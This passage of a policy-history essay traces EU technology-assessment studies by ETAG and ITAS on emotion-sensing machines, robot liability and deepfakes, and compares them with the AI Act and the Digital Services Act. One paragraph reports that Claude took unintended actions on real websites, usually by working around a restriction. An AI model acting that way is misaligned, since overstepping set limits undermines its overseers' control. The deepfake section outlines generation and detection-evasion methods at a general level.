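- how fast and in what direction the technology will develop
- which values are at stake
- whether existing rules are adequate

They proposed three responses, depending on how far the new technology resembles what the law already covers. If it is similar, governments can wait and see. If the similarity is uncertain, they should fund research on the technology's ethical, legal and social effects and encourage public debate. If it is not similar, they should revise the rules or write new ones.

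The ITAS researchers had judged how well existing rules fitted each use of emotion-reading and body-reading machines. Combining their judgements with the three responses gives this result:

| Use | Fit of existing rules | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Health care under professional supervision | Adequate, because rules for doctors and patients already apply | Similar: wait and see |
| Games, work and learning | Under pressure, because companies want the data for other purposes | Maybe similar: research and debate |
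| Assisted living at home | Under pressure and possibly soon inadequate, because relatives and untrained carers may have access to the data | Maybe similar, moving towards not similar: debate now and prepare new rules |
| Automatic surveillance | Inadequate | Not similar: revise the rules or write new ones |

The same sensor can therefore need strict rules in a football stadium but no new ones in a clinic. This is a good reason to regulate particular uses instead of the technology as a whole, as the AI Act later did for emotion recognition.

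But the scheme provides no way to decide whether two things are similar. A company selling a brain-wave headset to gamers could compare it to an ordinary controller, while a data protection authority might compare it to a medical device. Van Est and colleagues accepted that choosing the comparison is a political decision. Waiting is safe only if someone notices when a technology moves from one use to another. The ITAS researchers therefore recommended a body to monitor developments and give early warnings. They also wanted data protection law reformed and more research on systems with privacy and user control built in.

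### Ethics in the Commission and two events in Parliament

The project's most specific criticism was of the European Commission's department for information society and media, which funded most EU research on information technology and neural engineering. It had no equivalent of the directorate for science and society in the Commission's research department, which supported work on the effects of new technologies. It paid no ongoing attention to ethics and governance beyond the standard ethical review of individual projects. Van Est and Stemerding thought that officials took the benefits of information technology for granted, but had stopped doing so with biotechnology after the public disputes over genetically modified food and cloning.

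The EU did fund some research on the ethics of machines, including ETHICBOTS, a project on the ethics of robots and software agents that ITAS drew on. The complaint was that such work depended on single projects, with no permanent office to support them. The researchers asked the Commission to take a more active role in research and public debate on all four fields.

They presented the project twice in the European Parliament in Brussels. At a conference on 10 November 2010, MEPs and experts discussed the survey of the four fields. A workshop on 11 October 2011 covered the four case studies and a draft of the final report. Each event led to a separate report, and the final study appeared 14 months after the workshop.

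### The early expectations and AI in December 2026

The technical forecasts in ETAG's studies were mostly too cautious. Computers could hold a spoken conversation less than 20 years after doubts about this were reported in 2006. In the 2011 report, one expert still expected that machines would lack the social knowledge needed for realistic conversation for many years. The ITAS authors considered an agent that could reliably search for information to be largely a vision. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours.

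Simon and Newell's prediction about theorems has also come true, nearly six decades after their deadline. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. The systems behind such results are neural networks without bodies, so the embodied approach that ITAS emphasised was not the only way forward.

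Moravec's paradox still partly holds. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered at least 96% correctly on a single try, but problems with visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

*Making Perfect Life* was most sceptical about Kurzweil's singularity, already disputed at the 2006 workshop. It called such visions quasi-religious and cited a 2008–2009 panel of American AI researchers that considered an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control unlikely. Neither has happened, but AI now speeds up its own development. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, by the independent evaluator METR, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October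 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research.

The same American panel had asked for research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and this advice looks better than its forecast. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction. The company considered the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

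The ethical analysis has held up better than the forecasts. ITAS had expected language to draw people into relationships with machines, and had worried especially about children. One of its experts had predicted that companies would have to answer for their systems even when those systems acted with some autonomy. In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* in Tech Policy Press. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different age groups.

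## 2013 to 2026: later studies, deepfakes and European law on robots and AI

After Making Perfect Life, ETAG worked mainly on other subjects, such as cloud computing and food supply. It returned to disability and enhancement in 2016 with two foresight studies. In 2020 it returned to artificial intelligence with a study of deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made or altered with AI so that people seem to say or do things they did not. In the meantime, the Parliament had asked for European rules on robots.

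### Two foresight studies

Van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos (2016), in *How will robots change our lives?*, describe the three-phase foresight method that STOA was using at the time. Researchers first survey a technology and its trends, then write scenarios about its possible effects. In the last phase, legal backcasting, they work backwards from the scenarios to the laws that might need changing.

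ETAG planned to use this method in its study of assistive technologies for people with disabilities, which ran from February 2016 to April 2017. According to ITAS, the study covered deaf and hard-of-hearing people, blind and visually impaired people, and people with autism. The team wanted to find out how well present and future devices met these groups' needs at school and at work.

The second study ran from October 2016 to January 2018 and covered 3D printing in medicine, including printed tissue and organs, drugs, personalised prostheses and exoskeletons. Christopher Coenen, first author of the 2009 enhancement study, was the contact. The plan included enhancement as well as medical recovery, since a printed limb or exoskeleton might do more than restore a lost ability. The researchers also intended to look at science fiction and at hobbyists who experiment outside laboratories, because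 both shape what people expect of the technology.

Neither study was finished when the Parliament voted on robots in February 2017.

### The 2017 resolution on robots

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the Commission to propose a directive. The Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, so the resolution was a non-binding request. Mady Delvaux, an MEP from Luxembourg, had drafted it for the legal affairs committee.

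The resolution cites only one STOA study, on the ethics of cyber-physical systems, which are networks of computers, robots and AI that act on the physical world. ETAG did not write the study, which the consultancy Technopolis Group lists among its own reports as *Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016). According to Van Woensel and McCormack's *Will autonomous machines make us safer?* (2016), a Technopolis researcher and a professor at Loughborough University wrote one of the study's technical briefing papers.

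Van Woensel and colleagues report that the legal affairs committee had asked for this study to inform a working group on robotics, which Delvaux chaired. Delvaux then drew on the group's debates in drafting the resolution. STOA's staff unit helped to write the charter annexed to the resolution, which contains a code of conduct for robotics engineers and model licences for designers and users. The resolution does not mention ETAG.

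Some passages still resemble ETAG's earlier findings. The European Parliament thought existing law would not cover all the damage done by robots that learn from their own experience, because nobody can fully foresee their behaviour. ITAS had described the same problem in 2011. The Parliament suggested remedies including compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a fund for uninsured damage. It also wanted a trainer's responsibility to grow with the length of the robot's training. ITAS's experts had similarly compared a robot's owner to a parent.

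The two texts differ on recording what robots do. The Parliament wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that stores every transaction, including the logic behind each decision. It also held that people must always be able to get an AI system's computations in a form they can understand. ITAS had warned in its 2011 chapter that a recorder could not explain a neural network's actions. If the drafters had worked from that chapter, they would probably have mentioned this problem.

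The best-known suggestion in the resolution was to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. The ITAS researchers had seen no case for robot rights, but liability is a separate question. A company is also a legal person that can owe compensation, although nobody thinks it can suffer. In the same resolution, Parliament said that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human.

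The EU has not created electronic persons. In 2024 it revised its product liability directive to cover software, including AI, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

The passages on enhancement are more practical than ETAG's 2009 study. The Parliament worried that someone might hack or switch off a device inside a person's body, or that a manufacturer might stop supplying software updates. It suggested that manufacturers deposit their designs and source code with independent bodies that could take over maintenance. It also asked for ethics committees in hospitals and for equal access. Coenen and colleagues had also raised fairness. The Parliament did not choose among their strategies for permitting or restricting enhancement.

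Other similarities include a warning that children and elderly people could become emotionally attached to robots, and a proposal for a European agency to monitor robotics and AI. By 2017 these ideas were common in the wider debate on robots, so the similarities do not show that MEPs took them from ETAG.

### The deepfake study

The deepfake project began in 2020, when the Commission was preparing a law on AI. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021. ETAG's report, *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (van Huijstee, van Boheemen et al., 2021), followed in July and aimed to influence both this proposal and the Digital Services Act, a planned law on online platforms. Three of the report's seven authors worked at the Rathenau Institute, two at ITAS, one at Fraunhofer ISI and one at the Technology Centre in Prague.

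The researchers reviewed scientific articles from 2019 to 2021 and 35 reports by organisations such as Europol and NATO, and browsed the forums where people make and exchange deepfakes. They also interviewed nine experts, including the co-founder of the research company Sensity, a strategist at Europol's cybercrime centre and the programme director of the human rights group WITNESS. Three outside reviewers then commented on the draft policy options. None of the interviewees or reviewers worked for a social media platform, although many of the options would place duties on platforms.

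#### How people make and detect deepfakes

The study describes two main techniques. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two programs trained against each other. One makes images and the other tries to distinguish them from real images, so the first learns to produce better fakes. An autoencoder reduces a face to its main features and rebuilds it with another expression. The software alters a video frame by frame.

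These methods can swap faces, change what a mouth appears to say, make someone appear to dance like a professional, or merge two people's faces into one passport photograph that both can use. Some programs needed only one picture of the target, or a few seconds of speech to copy a voice. The study also covered text generators, because a cloned voice is more convincing when its words match the speaker's style.

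Detectors look for signs such as missing blinks, blurred edges and sudden movements between frames. They can also check for the faint noise pattern that every camera sensor leaves in its pictures, which deepfake software often disrupts. But a detector that performs well on known fakes may fail on new ones, and small changes to a fake can prevent detection. Social media platforms also compress videos, which removes some clues.

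The authors expected this contest to continue indefinitely because the makers of fakes learn from every improvement in detection. In a GAN this learning is automatic, since half of the system is a detector. Many newer image and video generators instead use diffusion, in which a program learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step. Diffusion does not need a built-in detector, but people can still test their fakes against existing detectors, so the authors' main point also applies to diffusion.

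#### Three kinds of harm

Van Huijstee and colleagues classed the harms of deepfakes as psychological, financial or societal. Psychological harm was already common. Sensity estimated that 90% to 95% of deepfakes were pornography made without consent, and that about 90% of those targeted women. One chatbot on Telegram had produced fake nude pictures of more than 100,000 women.

Fraud was the main financial risk. In one case, a caller using a cloned voice persuaded the head of a British energy firm to transfer money to a Hungarian bank account. The study also considered fake announcements that could move share prices, but cited a judgement that deepfakes posed no serious threat to the global financial system.

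The societal harms included manipulated elections, false evidence in court and a general loss of trust. The evidence for these harms was mixed. One study found that deepfakes could make people believe in events that never happened, but no more often than text or audio. An online experiment with 278 people suggested that deepfakes might be more powerful than other disinformation, and surprisingly few participants recognised the fake.

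Suspicion of deepfakes can do damage even when there is no deepfake. In 2018, after Gabon's president had been out of sight for months, a video of him led to rumours that it was a deepfake, and soldiers later attempted a coup. In one experiment, warning people about fake videos made them distrust real ones too and did not make them better at telling the two apart. A politician caught on camera can exploit this distrust by calling the recording a fake, which researchers call the "liar's dividend".

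The 2021 study *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* predicted that malicious deepfakes would go from unlikely to moderately or highly likely by 2026. It also argued that the harm from one deepfake can spread. A fake sex video of a journalist, for example, may first humiliate her, then damage her newspaper, and finally discourage other women from public life.

#### What was wrong with the proposed AI Act

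The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by risk. It did not class deepfake technology as high-risk, but Article 52(3) required anyone who used AI to make a deepfake to disclose that the content was artificial. The van Huijstee study found several weaknesses in this:

- The proposal did not explain what a label should look like.
- The duty fell only on the person making the deepfake and not on the company providing the software.
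- The exceptions for free expression, art and science were so broad that many deepfakes might go unlabelled.
- It was unclear whether anyone who ignored the duty would face a penalty.
- Malicious users often hide their identity and would be unlikely to label their work.

The proposal also treated software that police use to detect deepfakes as high-risk, but not the software that makes them. The authors acknowledged that police detection could threaten people's rights, but thought some uses of deepfake technology were clearly high-risk too. They also thought a label would not repair the harm done by a pornographic deepfake.

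The law already gave deepfake victims some protection. EU data protection law normally requires a person's consent or another legal ground for using their face or voice, and most member states protect a person's image in some form. But victims often cannot find out who made the video, and may lack the money or strength to go to court.

#### Thirty-five options

The authors therefore recommended looking beyond the technology to every stage in the life of a deepfake. They set out policy options under five "dimensions":

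- technology: make software providers build in labelling, classify deepfake technology as high-risk, clarify which uses are banned, and teach AI developers about possible harm
- creation: set standards for labels, narrow the exceptions, ban some uses, extend criminal law, and seek agreements with foreign states
- circulation: make platforms detect and label deepfakes, let users appeal against removals, and slow the spread of content
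- target: help victims get legal and psychological support, give data protection authorities more resources, and issue guidance for courts on digital evidence
- audience: help people check where a video came from, teach media literacy, and support good journalism

Three further measures for institutions, such as preparing companies for fraud, brought the total to 35 options. The study did not rank them but did point out drawbacks. For instance, upload filters might block lawful speech, and ending online anonymity would expose criminals but also endanger whistleblowers. Keeping the best detection tools secret might stop forgers from learning to evade them, but would also leave journalists and others without protection.

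The breadth of the study's 35 options suits a problem with so many causes, but it gave MEPs little help in deciding what to do first. It also makes the study's influence harder to judge, because almost any later law on deepfakes would match at least one option.

### The advice and the law as adopted

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Article 3(60) defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content, generated or manipulated by AI, that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The wording is close to that of the Commission's 2021 proposal. ETAG's definition was narrower, covering only media showing people.

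The labelling duty is now in Article 50. The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, covers what platforms must do. The table below compares these laws with the study's main options.

| Option in the 2021 study | Law as adopted |
|---|---|
| Make software providers build in labelling | Taken up: providers must mark generated content in a form that machines can detect |
| Explain how to label | Partly taken up: the disclosure must be clear and come no later than a person's first exposure, with details left to codes of practice |
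| Narrow the exceptions | Largely taken up: evidently artistic or satirical works still need a disclosure, but it need not spoil the work; lawful use against crime remains exempt |
| Classify deepfake technology as high-risk | Not taken up in general, although AI meant to influence elections is high-risk |
| Clarify which deepfakes are banned | Not taken up in the 2024 text, which does not mention deepfakes in its list of banned practices |
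| Make platforms detect deepfakes | Partly taken up: no general duty to monitor, but marking deepfakes is one of the measures listed for very large platforms to reduce serious risks |
| Give users a way to report content and appeal | Taken up in the Digital Services Act |

Breaking the rules in Article 50 of the AI Act can cost a company up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A separate directive on violence against women, also from 2024, gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to create and share sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. The study had suggested reviewing criminal law for such gaps.

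Some of these matches clearly did not result from ETAG's work. The Parliament had called for a labelling requirement in February 2019, and the Commission had included one in its proposal before the study came out. The Commission's 2020 proposal for the Digital Services Act also already contained procedures for reporting content and appealing against removals.

The providers' duty to mark content and the narrower exception for art are better candidates for the study's influence, because both changed after July 2021. But the launch of ChatGPT in autumn 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, is another likely explanation. According to STOA's *AI-related activities*, the launch brought AI into general public debate. That gave legislators a strong reason to deal with generated content whether or not they had read the study.

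Neither the Parliament's publication page for the study nor KIT's 2023 announcement mentions a citation in an amendment or a committee debate.

#### Emotion recognition

The AI Act also regulates systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. It bans them in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It classes other uses as high-risk and generally requires operators to inform the people exposed to these systems.

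In Making Perfect Life, ETAG had also judged such systems by how they were used, but it was strictest about automatic surveillance, not about work and learning.

#### When the rules apply

The ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools has applied since February 2025. Under the 2024 text, Article 50 and most of the high-risk rules, including those on emotion recognition, were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules and giving providers of generators already on the market until February 2027 to mark their output. The dates in the original text may therefore no longer apply, and the current consolidated version is a safer guide for anyone who has to comply.

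### AI work under the 2023 contract

ITAS's list of completed studies includes no AI work by ETAG after the deepfake project, and STOA's overview of its AI activities does not mention the group. Neither is a full record of current projects, so ETAG may have done later AI work that neither lists.
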